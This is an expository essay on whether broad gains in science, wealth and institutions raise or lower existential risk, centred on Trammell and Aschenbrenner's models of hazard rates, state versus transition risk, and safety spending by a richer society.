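# Do gains in science, wealth, education and institutions speed up dangerous technologies?

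## The worry and the terms needed to test it

People who want to improve the far future have two main strategies. They can work on a particular danger, for example by securing nuclear material or building better tests for new viruses. Or they can attempt a *broad intervention*, an effort to make the world more capable in general through better science, more wealth, more education or more competent institutions. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether broad interventions reduce the chance of an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A more capable world can defend itself better, but it can also make more destructive weapons, deadlier pathogens and perhaps machines that nobody can control.

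Suppose a philanthropist can make all of science 10 percent faster. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) lists grants that might have roughly this effect: randomised trials inside the agencies that fund research, new kinds of research organisation, better training for programme managers, and systematic replication of important findings. A discovery that would have taken eleven years now takes ten. If the discovery is a cancer drug, having it a year earlier saves lives.

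But suppose also that one discovery due in eleven years will let a small group engineer a virus deadlier than anything in nature, and that another, due in twenty-two, will make such viruses harmless. Without the grants, the world is exposed from year 11 to year 22. With them, it is exposed from year 10 to year 20, so the danger starts a year sooner and lasts a year less.

Clancy also imagines a countermeasure that comes from artificial intelligence (AI), developed mostly outside the publicly funded institutions that the philanthropist is improving, so the grants don't speed it up. If it arrives in year 22, faster science lengthens the exposure from eleven years to twelve. If it arrives just before year 11, the world would have avoided the danger entirely without the grants. The grants have the same effect on science in all these cases, but they lower the risk only when they also speed up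 the countermeasure.

### The argument in premises

Stated generally, the worry runs like this:

1. Broad gains feed research of every kind.
2. Some of that research makes an existential catastrophe more likely.
3. Broad gains do not help protection more than they help danger.
4. So broad gains do not lower the risk of existential catastrophe, and they may raise it.

The best-known support for the opening premise comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Clancy quotes at length. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He estimated that governments that try to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. Much knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves both harmful and beneficial ends.

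Fields as intertwined as von Neumann described can still gain by different amounts. Clancy notes that a few large companies drive progress in AI, while fundamental advances in the life sciences still come mostly from academic laboratories. Reforming university grant-making would therefore speed up biology much more than AI. Assuming that a change speeds up "research of every kind" is a fair approximation for wealth or schooling, but a poorer one for most things a donor can fund.

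The least controversial step is that some research is dangerous. Clancy's main case is synthetic biology, which shows why general competence matters as well as research on weapons. He cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to bioweapons has been the difficulty of doing the biology, whereas would-be nuclear terrorists have lacked materials. If she is right, anything that makes biological research easier and skilled biologists more common reduces that obstacle, whether or not anyone intended to help make weapons.

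Most of the dispute is about protection. Under the premise, broad gains help vaccines, disease surveillance and arms control, but no more than they help dangerous technologies. People who accept the rest of the argument reject this premise for quite different reasons.

### How the question arose

For a long time few people thought the argument needed an answer, because progress had such a good record. *Flow-through effects* (2013), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, is a careful statement of the common view. Since the Industrial Revolution, life has improved on nearly every measure. Rich countries do better than poor ones on life expectancy, nutrition, education and civil rights. Past fears about technology have mostly not come true. For example, US emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, spiked in the middle of the twentieth century and then fell far below their peak.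 The post names global catastrophic risk as one of the strongest objections to this view. It replies briefly that humanity might have been safer had it never developed, but that from here faster development seems safer than slower.

Karnofsky (2013), a co-founder of GiveWell, answered at greater length two months later in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*. He accepted that faster development may let somebody design a terrible pandemic sooner. But he argued that it also brings forward the technology and resources for coping with one, and so shortens the time between a danger and its remedy. He added that many of the worst risks are probably ones nobody has thought of yet, and that general competence is the only way to prepare for them.

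Karnofsky limited the claim to slight or moderate changes in the overall pace, and he accepted that particular kinds of growth can still raise net risk. He also accepted that if people had identified a danger before it became technically possible and had a promising plan for averting it, slower development might be safer while they carried out the plan. He knew of no compelling example in 2013. His conclusion depends on the absence of such cases, and a reader today may think that some exist.

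In August 2013 Karnofsky discussed the subject by phone with Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead, who were all interested in how present choices affect the far future. The transcript is titled *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). Christiano's doubts extended beyond particular technologies. His *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) argued that speeding up progress changes how soon humanity reaches its eventual outcome, but not what that outcome is.

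*On progress and prosperity* (Christiano, 2014) addresses the inference from history. Better technology improves life at the time and makes still better technology possible later, which fully explains the good record. But this gives no reason to expect a benefit in the very long run, because material progress must eventually level off, and people living after that point will be equally well off whether it levelled off early or late. If the world of 1900 had existed in 1800, life in the nineteenth century would have been much better, but the same events would have followed a hundred years sooner. The long-run outcome could depend instead on how fast people create problems compared with how fast they solve them, which the historical record of rising living standards does not measure.

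This argument seems right but limited. It refutes the simple extrapolation from past to future, but not Karnofsky's claim about the gap between danger and remedy, which never relied on that extrapolation. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) makes the related point that however well historians of progress document its gains, their evidence doesn't show whether progress also makes humanity end sooner.

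In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed how unstable reasoning in this area can be, using the question of whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The first argument is that nanotechnology could bring medical advances and clean energy, which favors funding it. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, which counts against funding. But somebody will develop it anyway, and it is better that responsible people do so first, which favors funding again. The responsible developers are already ahead, however, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. The next argument is that nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish, so funding it now would leave more time. Finally, perhaps superintelligent AI should come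 first, since it could remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could do little about the danger from AI. Each step reverses the previous conclusion, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that he had reached the last one.

### Danger per year and danger in total

Arguments like these are hard to settle in words, partly because "risk" can mean several things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use definitions that have the merit of being exact. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. *Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If $\delta_t$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, the chance that a catastrophe never happens is

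$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt}$$

where the integral is the cumulative risk. The larger it is, the smaller the chance of survival.

In the engineered virus example, suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year during the eleven years of exposure and zero otherwise. Cumulative risk is then 11 × 0.01 = 0.11, and the chance of survival is $e^{-0.11}$, or about 89.6 percent. (Multiplying 0.99 by itself eleven times gives nearly the same answer.) Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, it reaches 1 after a thousand years, when the chance of having survived is 37 percent, and 5 after five thousand years, when the chance is below 1 percent. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time.

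If instead the rate starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.2, and humanity has about an 82 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. A long future therefore requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero fast enough. The *time of perils* hypothesis is that the rate is unusually high now and will become very low if humanity gets through the present period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with the philosopher David Thorstad that people have mostly asserted this hypothesis with little defence.

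Humans create almost all of the hazard that matters here. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add at most about 0.01 to cumulative risk over ten thousand years. Karnofsky is right that development protects against such hazards, but they pose little risk.

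Faster progress affects two kinds of human-made risk differently. A *state risk* lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having nuclear arsenals on alert, so each extra year adds to the total risk. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from taking a step, such as first deploying a new technology, and ends once the step is complete. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable largely because he judges the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. Someone who judged the state risks to be higher than the step risk would want the hardware sooner.

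*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on international restraint in AI development, models both kinds of hazard. Running AI systems at a given level of capability produces state hazard, and jumping quickly to a higher level produces step hazard. A pause stops the step hazard at once, but the state hazard continues and shrinks only as safety research accumulates. In the paper's baseline, a period of very rapid progress without a pause carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, with equal contributions from the two sources. Either source alone would give a 50 percent chance, and the combined chance is 75 percent rather than 100 because only the hazards add. The 75 percent is an assumption chosen to set up the model, not a measurement.

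A *uniform speed-up* makes every technology, dangerous or protective, arrive sooner by the same proportion. *Differential technological development* is the proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones come first. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford) gives the example of pushing society toward vaccines for neglected tropical diseases and away from tools that could help someone make a bioweapon. Crawford, who belongs to a movement that champions technological progress, agrees that such steering is possible but thinks it is hard to know in advance which technologies to favor.

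### Three questions that people run together

With these terms, the claim that broad gains "raise risk" splits into three separate questions, and the philanthropist's grants give different answers to them.

In year 10, the grants raise the danger per year, or hazard rate, from zero to 1 percent. Anyone alive then would notice a more dangerous world and might reasonably blame the grants. If the grants also bring the countermeasure forward, the hazard rate in year 21 drops from 1 percent to zero, but nobody in year 10 can see that yet.

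**Does the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe rise?** This depends on the whole path of the hazard rate. Without the grants, the chance is about 10.4 percent. It falls to about 9.5 percent if the grants speed up both the virus and the countermeasure, and rises to about 11.3 percent if they speed up the virus alone. This question matters most to people concerned with humanity's survival, and the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe can fall even while the danger per year is rising.

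**Does protection gain relative to danger?** The answer depends on whether the gain is measured in proportion or in years. When everything moves 10 percent faster, neither side gains in proportion, but protection gains in years, because the countermeasure comes two years sooner and the virus only one. Total risk falls only because of that extra year, which matters because the danger in this example is a state risk, one that builds up over time. If the danger were a single experiment with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation, running it a year earlier would not change the 5 percent.

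So even if broad gains do not help protection proportionally more than danger, the conclusion drawn from that premise can be false. The conclusion needs either a further claim about the sort of risk at stake or a measure of protection based on its effect on total risk. In this stricter sense, a change is *differentially protective* if it adds more to protection than to danger, so that total risk falls. Whether science, wealth, education or better institutions meet that test depends on which dangers and defences they affect, and how soon.

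## What happens to total risk when everything speeds up equally

A uniform speed-up is the simplest broad gain to analyse, because it changes the pace of development without favouring any field. No grant or reform has exactly this effect, but studying one shows what pace alone does to risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model that has no government, safety budget or economy. Technology rises without limit, and the hazard rate depends only on its level. "Technology" here covers everything, so a single level might combine a widespread ability to engineer pathogens with quick detection of new diseases. The hazard rate may therefore rise or fall as the level rises.

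### Less time at each level

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, and the world needs a century to reach a level of technology at which the danger disappears. Cumulative risk is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which gives about a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If everything moves twice as fast and the annual hazard rate stays the same, the world reaches that level in 50 years. Cumulative risk falls to 0.05 and the chance of catastrophe to about 4.9 percent, because the world spends half as many years in danger.

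The general proof adds up risk by level of technology instead of by year. Write $\delta(A)$ for the hazard rate at level $A$, and $\dot A$ for the speed of progress, meaning the number of levels gained per year. The world spends $1/\dot A$ years at each level, so each level contributes $\delta(A)/\dot A$ to the total:

$$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

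Faster progress makes the denominator larger and leaves the numerator alone. It therefore cannot raise cumulative risk, however dangerous the levels ahead may be.

Speeding everything up can raise the danger per year for a time while lowering the total, as with the philanthropist's grants. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for a century, 0.4 percent for the next, then zero. Cumulative risk, the sum of the yearly rates, is 0.5, and humanity has about a 61 percent chance of getting through. At double speed, each period lasts only 50 years. The hazard rate in year 60 is then 0.4 percent instead of 0.1, but cumulative risk falls to 0.25, and the chance of getting through rises to about 78 percent.

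Any single acceleration raises humanity's chance of survival modestly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a path on which the hazard rate today is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. A sudden ten-year jump ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result also holds only if the lead lasts. If technology jumps ahead for a few years and then drops back to where it would have been anyway, the world spends those years at a higher level of technology instead of a lower one, which raises risk if the higher level is more dangerous.

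On some paths, a temporary burst doesn't change cumulative risk. If the hazard rate doesn't fall toward zero fast enough, cumulative risk is infinite, and removing a few years of it leaves it infinite. A permanent speed-up can make it finite. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year and falls in inverse proportion to the level of technology. If technology gains the same fixed amount every year, the hazard rate falls too slowly and catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology instead grows by 2 percent a year, cumulative risk is 0.5, and at 4 percent it is 0.25.

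Permanent stagnation is the opposite extreme. The hazard rate stays forever at the positive value it had when progress stopped, so a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower than it is now, but people would face the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the following century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

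### Risks that come from the step

All of this concerns state risk. Suppose instead that five hazardous experiments lie ahead, each with a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. The chance that at least one does so is $1-0.99^5$, or about 4.9 percent. This chance is the same whether the experiments are spread over fifty years or five.

This assumes that an experiment is equally risky whatever else is happening. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax the assumption by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress, $\dot A$, raised to a power $\zeta$ (zeta). Since the world spends $1/\dot A$ years at each level, the risk at that level is proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta-1}$. Doubling the speed multiplies that risk by $2^{\zeta-1}$. For the five experiments, the effect is as follows.

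| Exponent $\zeta$ | Effect of double speed on the risk of each step | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | halves it | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | cuts it by 29% | 3.5% |
| 1 | none | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | raises it by 41% | 6.9% |
| 2 | doubles it | 9.6% |

With an exponent of zero, the formula reduces to state risk. An exponent above 1 means that steps taken together are riskier than the same steps taken one after another.

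There are reasons to expect either. Two hazardous technologies that arrive together may compete for the same few inspectors, and lessons from accidents with one come too late for the other. But one precaution can cover several steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They do not settle on a value for the exponent, and it probably differs from one technology to the next.

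An exponent of 1 also describes the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Chad Jones published in 2016. In this model, each proportional increase in technology, such as a doubling, carries the same risk of human extinction. If a doubling carries a 1 percent risk, seven doublings carry about 6.8 percent. Those doublings take roughly 240 years at 2 percent growth and 120 at 4 percent, but the total risk is the same. If growth never ends, extinction eventually becomes certain. Under standard assumptions about how fast extra consumption loses its value, the best plan in the model is to grow until technology reaches a certain level and then stop, but the speed of getting there doesn't change the total risk.

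Stopping and slowing down therefore affect total risk differently. If all the danger lies in the steps, stopping is the safest course because nobody takes the remaining ones, while slowing down only postpones them. If all the danger lies in the present state of the world, stopping is the worst course, and slowing down is also bad, but less so.

Readers of earlier versions of the model often objected on this point. In a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter asked what would happen if growth halted for a thousand years. The model kept the hazard rate constant, but the commenter expected it to drop almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. The commenter also expected a sudden leap to the end of growth to carry a lot of risk, while the model gave almost none. Both intuitions are correct if risk is transitional, meaning it comes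 from inventing new technologies, and wrong to the extent that existing arsenals and pathogens stay dangerous without further invention.

Another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, includes the objection that speeding through is less attractive if present risk is low and the peak ahead is high. This is a good argument for stopping but a poor one for slowing down. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year today, and we must get through a century at 1 percent a year to reach permanent safety. Going ahead carries a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. Stopping carries a chance of about 10 percent over the next thousand years, rising to 63 percent only after ten thousand. Somebody who cares mainly about the next few millennia should want to stop. But if the world is going to cross the peak anyway, crossing it in half the time cuts the chance of catastrophe to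 39 percent, and a faster crossing removes more total risk when the peak is higher.

Real development presumably carries both kinds of risk, so there can be a safest speed. Suppose that at the present pace a stage of development brings 0.1 of cumulative state risk and 0.025 of transition risk, for a total of 0.125, and that the exponent is 2. At double speed the state risk halves and the transition risk doubles, so the total falls to 0.1. At four times the present speed it is back to 0.125. Double speed is therefore the safest. Very slow progress is worse than any of these speeds, because state risk grows without limit as the pace approaches zero.

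The main result in the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper is that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business blog, quotes the paper's qualification that when the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk and the safest rate can be finite. The article still concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". That does not follow, because even if the safest rate is positive, we could already be growing faster than it. A world already moving at four times the pace in the example above would become safer by slowing down.

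### Bostrom's lever

Bostrom considers the same choice in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down the large-scale development of the human condition, including technology, the economy and institutions, while individual lives go on at their usual pace. He asks whether we should want somebody to pull it.

Considering only state risks, Bostrom favours acceleration, provided that humanity has a realistic prospect of reaching an era of much lower risk. If some future step were certain to destroy everyone, he would favour slowing down so that more generations could live first, but he thinks such certainty is too pessimistic. He bases his own judgement on the size of the risks and benefits of delay. An existential catastrophe would be very unlikely if technology froze at its present level for a decade, but a decade's delay before the most dangerous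 steps might let people prepare for them much better.

Bostrom's argument depends on some of the protection not slowing down with the technology, a possibility that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model leaves out. If the lever slowed everything equally, including preparation, the extra decade would be useless, because people would reach each step exactly as well prepared as before. The decade helps because individuals keep thinking, arguing and learning at their normal speed while the dangerous technology is delayed.

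### Protection on its own clock

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result that shows how much this can matter. Let the hazard rate be the product of two things. One is the level of technology, which grows as $(1+t)^k$ and makes the world more dangerous as it rises. The other is an index that falls as $(1+t)^{-2}$, because policies and tools that do not depend on technology get better with the passage of time. Cumulative risk is then

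$$\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k}\,(1+t)^{-2}\,dt=\frac{1}{1-k}\qquad\text{for } k<1$$

and infinite for any larger $k$. If $t$ counts centuries, the hazard rate today is about 1 percent a year.

| Growth exponent $k$ | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Faster technology still shortens the time spent at each level, as in the proof. But it also brings the world to each level earlier, when protection is weaker, and in this case the second effect is larger. If protection sped up as well, the original result would hold again. For example, when both technology and protection run at double speed on the path with $k=0.5$, cumulative risk falls from 2 to 1 and the chance of survival rises from 14 to 37 percent.

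The formula is artificial, but many protective processes seem to take a certain number of years however fast research moves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, twenty-three years after the first use of nuclear weapons, and negotiators had to build up trust and precedent in the meantime. Public norms change partly as older generations die, since many people keep the attitudes to war or new technology that they formed when young. Some harms take decades to appear in the body, so more money can't shorten a twenty-year safety study to two years.

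None of these processes is completely independent of technology. Better communication speeds up diplomacy, and a frightening demonstration can produce in months an agreement that would otherwise have taken years. The world probably lies somewhere between the model in which protection automatically keeps pace with technology and the one in which technology has no effect on protection. The conclusion about total risk can reverse depending on how much of our protection advances at the same speed regardless of technology, which is an empirical question.

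In two recent models of AI development, part of the risk depends on calendar time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety knowledge accumulates at a constant rate per calendar year as long as the share of resources going to safety research stays fixed. A year of such research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses nearly the same rate, which halves the hazard every eight months. In this second model, as in Jones's, step risk depends on how far AI capability moves and not on how fast, while slower research adds state risk because more months pass at each level.

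Under these assumptions, a pause lowers total hazard whenever $R$ is greater than $h/\sigma$. Here $R$ is the hazard that still lies ahead without a pause, $h$ is the state hazard per year when the pause starts, and $\sigma$ is the yearly rate at which safety knowledge reduces hazard, about 1.03. The threshold $h/\sigma$ is therefore roughly one year's state hazard at the current level. It follows because a pause of $T$ years adds $h(1-e^{-\sigma T})/\sigma$ of state hazard and removes $R(1-e^{-\sigma T})$ of later hazard, and the bracketed factor is the same in both. With $h = 0.1$ and $R = 1$, a one-year pause adds about 0.06 and removes about 0.64.

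The benefit of the pause depends almost entirely on $\sigma$, which the second paper fits to a judgement about risk, and on research staying as productive during the pause as before it. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying the next, more capable system, protection does not improve just because time passes, and most of the benefit disappears.

### Arriving sooner at the same place

Christiano's view that faster progress changes when humanity arrives, but not where, holds in these models if every serious danger comes from a step and the risk of each step does not depend on the pace. A uniform speed-up then makes every step happen earlier without changing the chance of survival. The view is wrong to the extent that state risk exists, but the correction may be small. With a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year, bringing everything forward by one year adds at most 0.1 percentage points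 to the chance of survival, about as much as lowering the risk of a single step from 5 percent to 4.9 percent.

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord questions whether reaching the same destination early is harmless. He asks what happens to humanity's end if all progress, moral and institutional as well as technological, comes a year earlier.

If humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, advancing progress by a year is good, because humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains one at the final quality, which could be far higher. But if progress itself leads to the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year at today's quality and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on, which brings the better songs sooner but leaves the listener with one song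 fewer.

Suppose a year at the final quality of life is worth ten times a year now. If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year gains 10 and loses 1. If the advance also brings the end date forward by a year, it only loses 1. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of a fixed end date is 10 percent, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. Above that chance, advancing progress is good on these numbers. Ord does not claim that advancing progress is bad, only that its value depends on what will finally end humanity. The problem is easy to miss in economic models, which tend either to let progress run forever or to discount future welfare so heavily that the end hardly counts.

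Ord's conclusion seems to conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mostly because they measure different things. In the bad case, Ord takes the end as given and asks how much life comes before it, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a man-made catastrophe has to happen at all. Their state-risk model fits between Ord's two cases. In that model, skipping a year loses a year of life but also avoids that year's hazard. If that hazard is 0.1 percent, the trade is worthwhile when the expected future is worth more than about a thousand years like this one.

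### Betting on an unknown sign

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model without policy, there is no reason to expect more advanced technology to be safer, but they argue that we should still want to speed up. Suppose technology always pushes the hazard rate in one direction, but we don't know which. If it always makes the world more dangerous, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it always makes the world safer, moving faster shortens the dangerous period. Speeding up therefore either lowers the chance of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. The same reasoning applies to a hazard rate that rises and falls, as long as the only question is whether it eventually falls toward zero quickly enough.

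The argument is valid, but "cannot hurt" refers only to the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that when catastrophe is certain, acceleration can still bring it sooner. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year for the next 200 years and 0.2 percent a year after that. Civilisation's expected future is then about 690 years. If progress doubles in speed, so that the dangerous era begins after 100 years, the expected future falls to about 595 years. Nearly a century of human life is a serious loss, even though the probability of eventual catastrophe is 1 in both cases.

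Whether speeding up is worthwhile depends on the value of a very long future. Suppose that, after the same 200 years, the hazard rate might instead fall to zero. If it does, doubling the speed raises the chance of lasting indefinitely from 98 to 99 percent. If the two outcomes are equally likely, speeding up is better when an indefinite future is worth more than about 9,500 years. If the hazard rate has only a 1 percent chance of falling to zero, the future has to be worth about 940,000 years. Some longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) would choose to speed up even with a 1 percent chance, but most governments would not do so even with a 50 percent chance.

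The more serious weakness is the assumption that risk depends only on technology. In the fixed-clock example, more technology is always more dangerous, but catastrophe is not certain because protection improves over calendar time. Humanity has a 14 percent chance of survival at $k=0.5$, and a push that raises $k$ to 1 reduces that chance to zero. Someone who accepted the push, reasoning that a harmful trend must already have doomed everyone, would have given up that chance. The argument also fails if some steps are riskier together than one after another, or if humanity could stop before the worst of them.

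Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the advice that follows from the policy-free model as accelerating "on the blind hope" that the trend in risk reverses. They go on to argue that rising wealth gives people a reason to reverse it by spending more on safety. The unknown-sign argument assumes that technologies arrive in a fixed order and compares only how fast they arrive. Anyone who seriously suspects that the present order leads to certain catastrophe has much more to gain from changing the order than from changing the speed.

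## Whether richer societies buy more safety

Speeding everything up helps a world already heading for safety, but it doesn't show that ours is. Growing wealth might be a reason to think so. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, because they have a better life to lose. A society that acted on this would give up more and more consumption to lower the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the result can be an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, on which risk first rises as technology advances and then falls as a richer society spends more on safety. The name comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

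### A planner who trades consumption for safety

The model has a single planner who chooses for the whole world. Technology at time $t$ would let people consume at most $A_t$, and this maximum grows at a constant rate $g$. The planner lets them consume a fraction $x_t$ of it, so consumption is $C_t = A_t x_t$. The rest goes to safety, either as spending (on monitoring for new diseases, say) or as goods that people do without because the planner has banned a risky way of making them. The hazard rate is

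$$\delta_t=\bar\delta\,A_t^{\alpha}\,x_t^{\beta}$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the overall scale. The exponent $\alpha$ is positive, so without any safety effort more technology always means more danger. This is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, and it means that any fall in risk has to come from policy. The exponent $\beta$ measures how well sacrifices work. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if $x$ stays the same, while halving $x$ cuts it to a quarter. So if technology doubles and the planner halves $x$ to keep consumption where it was, the hazard rate halves.

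That last step works only if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$. Otherwise the hazard rate would not fall even if people put all the gains from growth into safety, and the only way to lower it would be to shrink consumption toward zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this would amount to destroying civilisation by other means. They also assume that $\beta$ is above 1, so that the first safety measures do more good than later ones.

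An extra dollar is worth $C^{-\gamma}$ to someone whose consumption is $C$, where $\gamma$ (gamma) is the curvature of utility. With $\gamma=1$, doubling consumption halves the value of the next dollar, and with $\gamma=1.5$ it cuts that value by about 65 percent.

Now suppose the planner considers giving up 1 percent of consumption. The cost is proportional to $C_t\times C_t^{-\gamma}$, or $C_t^{1-\gamma}$. In return the hazard rate falls by $\beta$ percent, which is worth $\beta\delta_t v_t$, where $v_t$ is the value of humanity's future, discounted at a yearly rate $\rho$ (rho). At first people are poor, the hazard rate is low, and the cost is larger than the benefit. The planner therefore buys no safety at all, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually the two become equal, and from then on the planner gives up just enough consumption to maintain

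$$C_t^{1-\gamma}=\beta\,\delta_t\,v_t$$

### Why the curvature has to exceed 1

In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1. This is because the left side of the equation above, the value of a 1 percent increase in consumption, shrinks as people grow richer only when $\gamma$ is above 1. It stays the same when $\gamma$ is exactly 1 and grows when $\gamma$ is below 1.

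With $\gamma$ above 1, there is also a limit to how much consumption alone can improve life, so the value of the future levels off. The left side keeps shrinking while $v_t$ stays roughly constant, so the hazard rate must shrink too. It eventually falls by a constant percentage each year, fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

With $\gamma$ equal to 1, the left side stays constant while the value of the future grows linearly. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow for long-run survival. With the other parameters set as in the simulation below, the hazard rate is eventually about $1/t$ a year. The chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is then 10 percent, as is the chance of surviving from year 10,000 to year 100,000.

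With $\gamma$ below 1, the value of consumption rises as fast as the value of survival, so the planner never has a reason to push the hazard rate below a certain level. With $\gamma=0.5$ and the other parameters unchanged, that level is 0.5 percent a year, which gives humanity about 200 more years on average. As society grows richer, it spends more on safety every year, but its technology becomes more dangerous at the same pace, so it never becomes safe.

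*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy in which AI drives growth but might also cause extinction, and it finds a similar dividing line. When curvature is above 1, the model's planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI would speed up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more, and the amount depends more on how fast AI makes the economy grow.

### The simulation

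Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the planner's best path with these values.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | discount rate | 2% a year |
| $\gamma$ | curvature of utility | 1.5 |
| $g$ | growth of technology | 2% a year |
| $A_0$ | starting level of technology | 2 |
| $\alpha$ | effect of technology on the hazard rate | 1 |
| $\beta$ | effect of $x$ on the hazard rate | 2 |
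| $\bar\delta$ | scale of the hazard rate | 0.00012 |

The first three values are central estimates from macroeconomics. If year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, year 75 is the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the last three values so that the hazard rate would be about 0.1 percent today, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and would start to fall around year 100. They therefore set the date of the peak as an input to the simulation and did not forecast it.

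The hazard rate rises by 2 percent a year until it reaches about 0.18 percent around 2049. Until then the planner spends nothing on safety, and afterwards spending climbs steeply. When the equations are solved forward, the planner gives up nearly half of potential consumption by 2100 and about 70 percent by 2150. People in 2100 still consume more than twice as much as people do today. The hazard rate returns to its present level only around 2150, and in the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year.

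Society's chance of lasting indefinitely from now on is about 65 percent. About nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, during the slow decline, so the result depends much more on how a very rich society behaves over centuries than on the next few decades.

A ten-year leap forward in technology, which multiplies $A$ by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, removes the risk of the next ten years from the total. That risk is

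$$0.001\int_0^{10}e^{0.02t}\,dt\approx 0.011$$

so the chance of survival rises by about 1.1 percent of 65 percent, which gives the 0.7 percentage points mentioned earlier. This is a small return on a permanent 22 percent increase in what the whole world can produce, and no philanthropist could achieve anything near that increase.

If a temporary boost raises technology by 10 percent for a few years before the peak, the hazard rate is 10 percent higher in those years, because the planner is not yet spending on safety. After the peak, the same boost lowers the hazard rate by about 2 percent, because a richer planner gives up enough extra consumption for safety to more than cancel the added danger. A permanent acceleration helps whether it comes before or after the peak. It can also help before it begins, because the future is worth more if the planner expects faster growth, and that justifies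 more caution now.

Greater concern for the future lowers the hazard rate more than greater wealth does here. In the long run, making the world permanently 10 percent richer lowers it by about 2 percent, whereas dividing the discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7 percent. With the simulation's $\alpha$ and $\beta$, wealth has the larger effect only if $\gamma$ is above 3.

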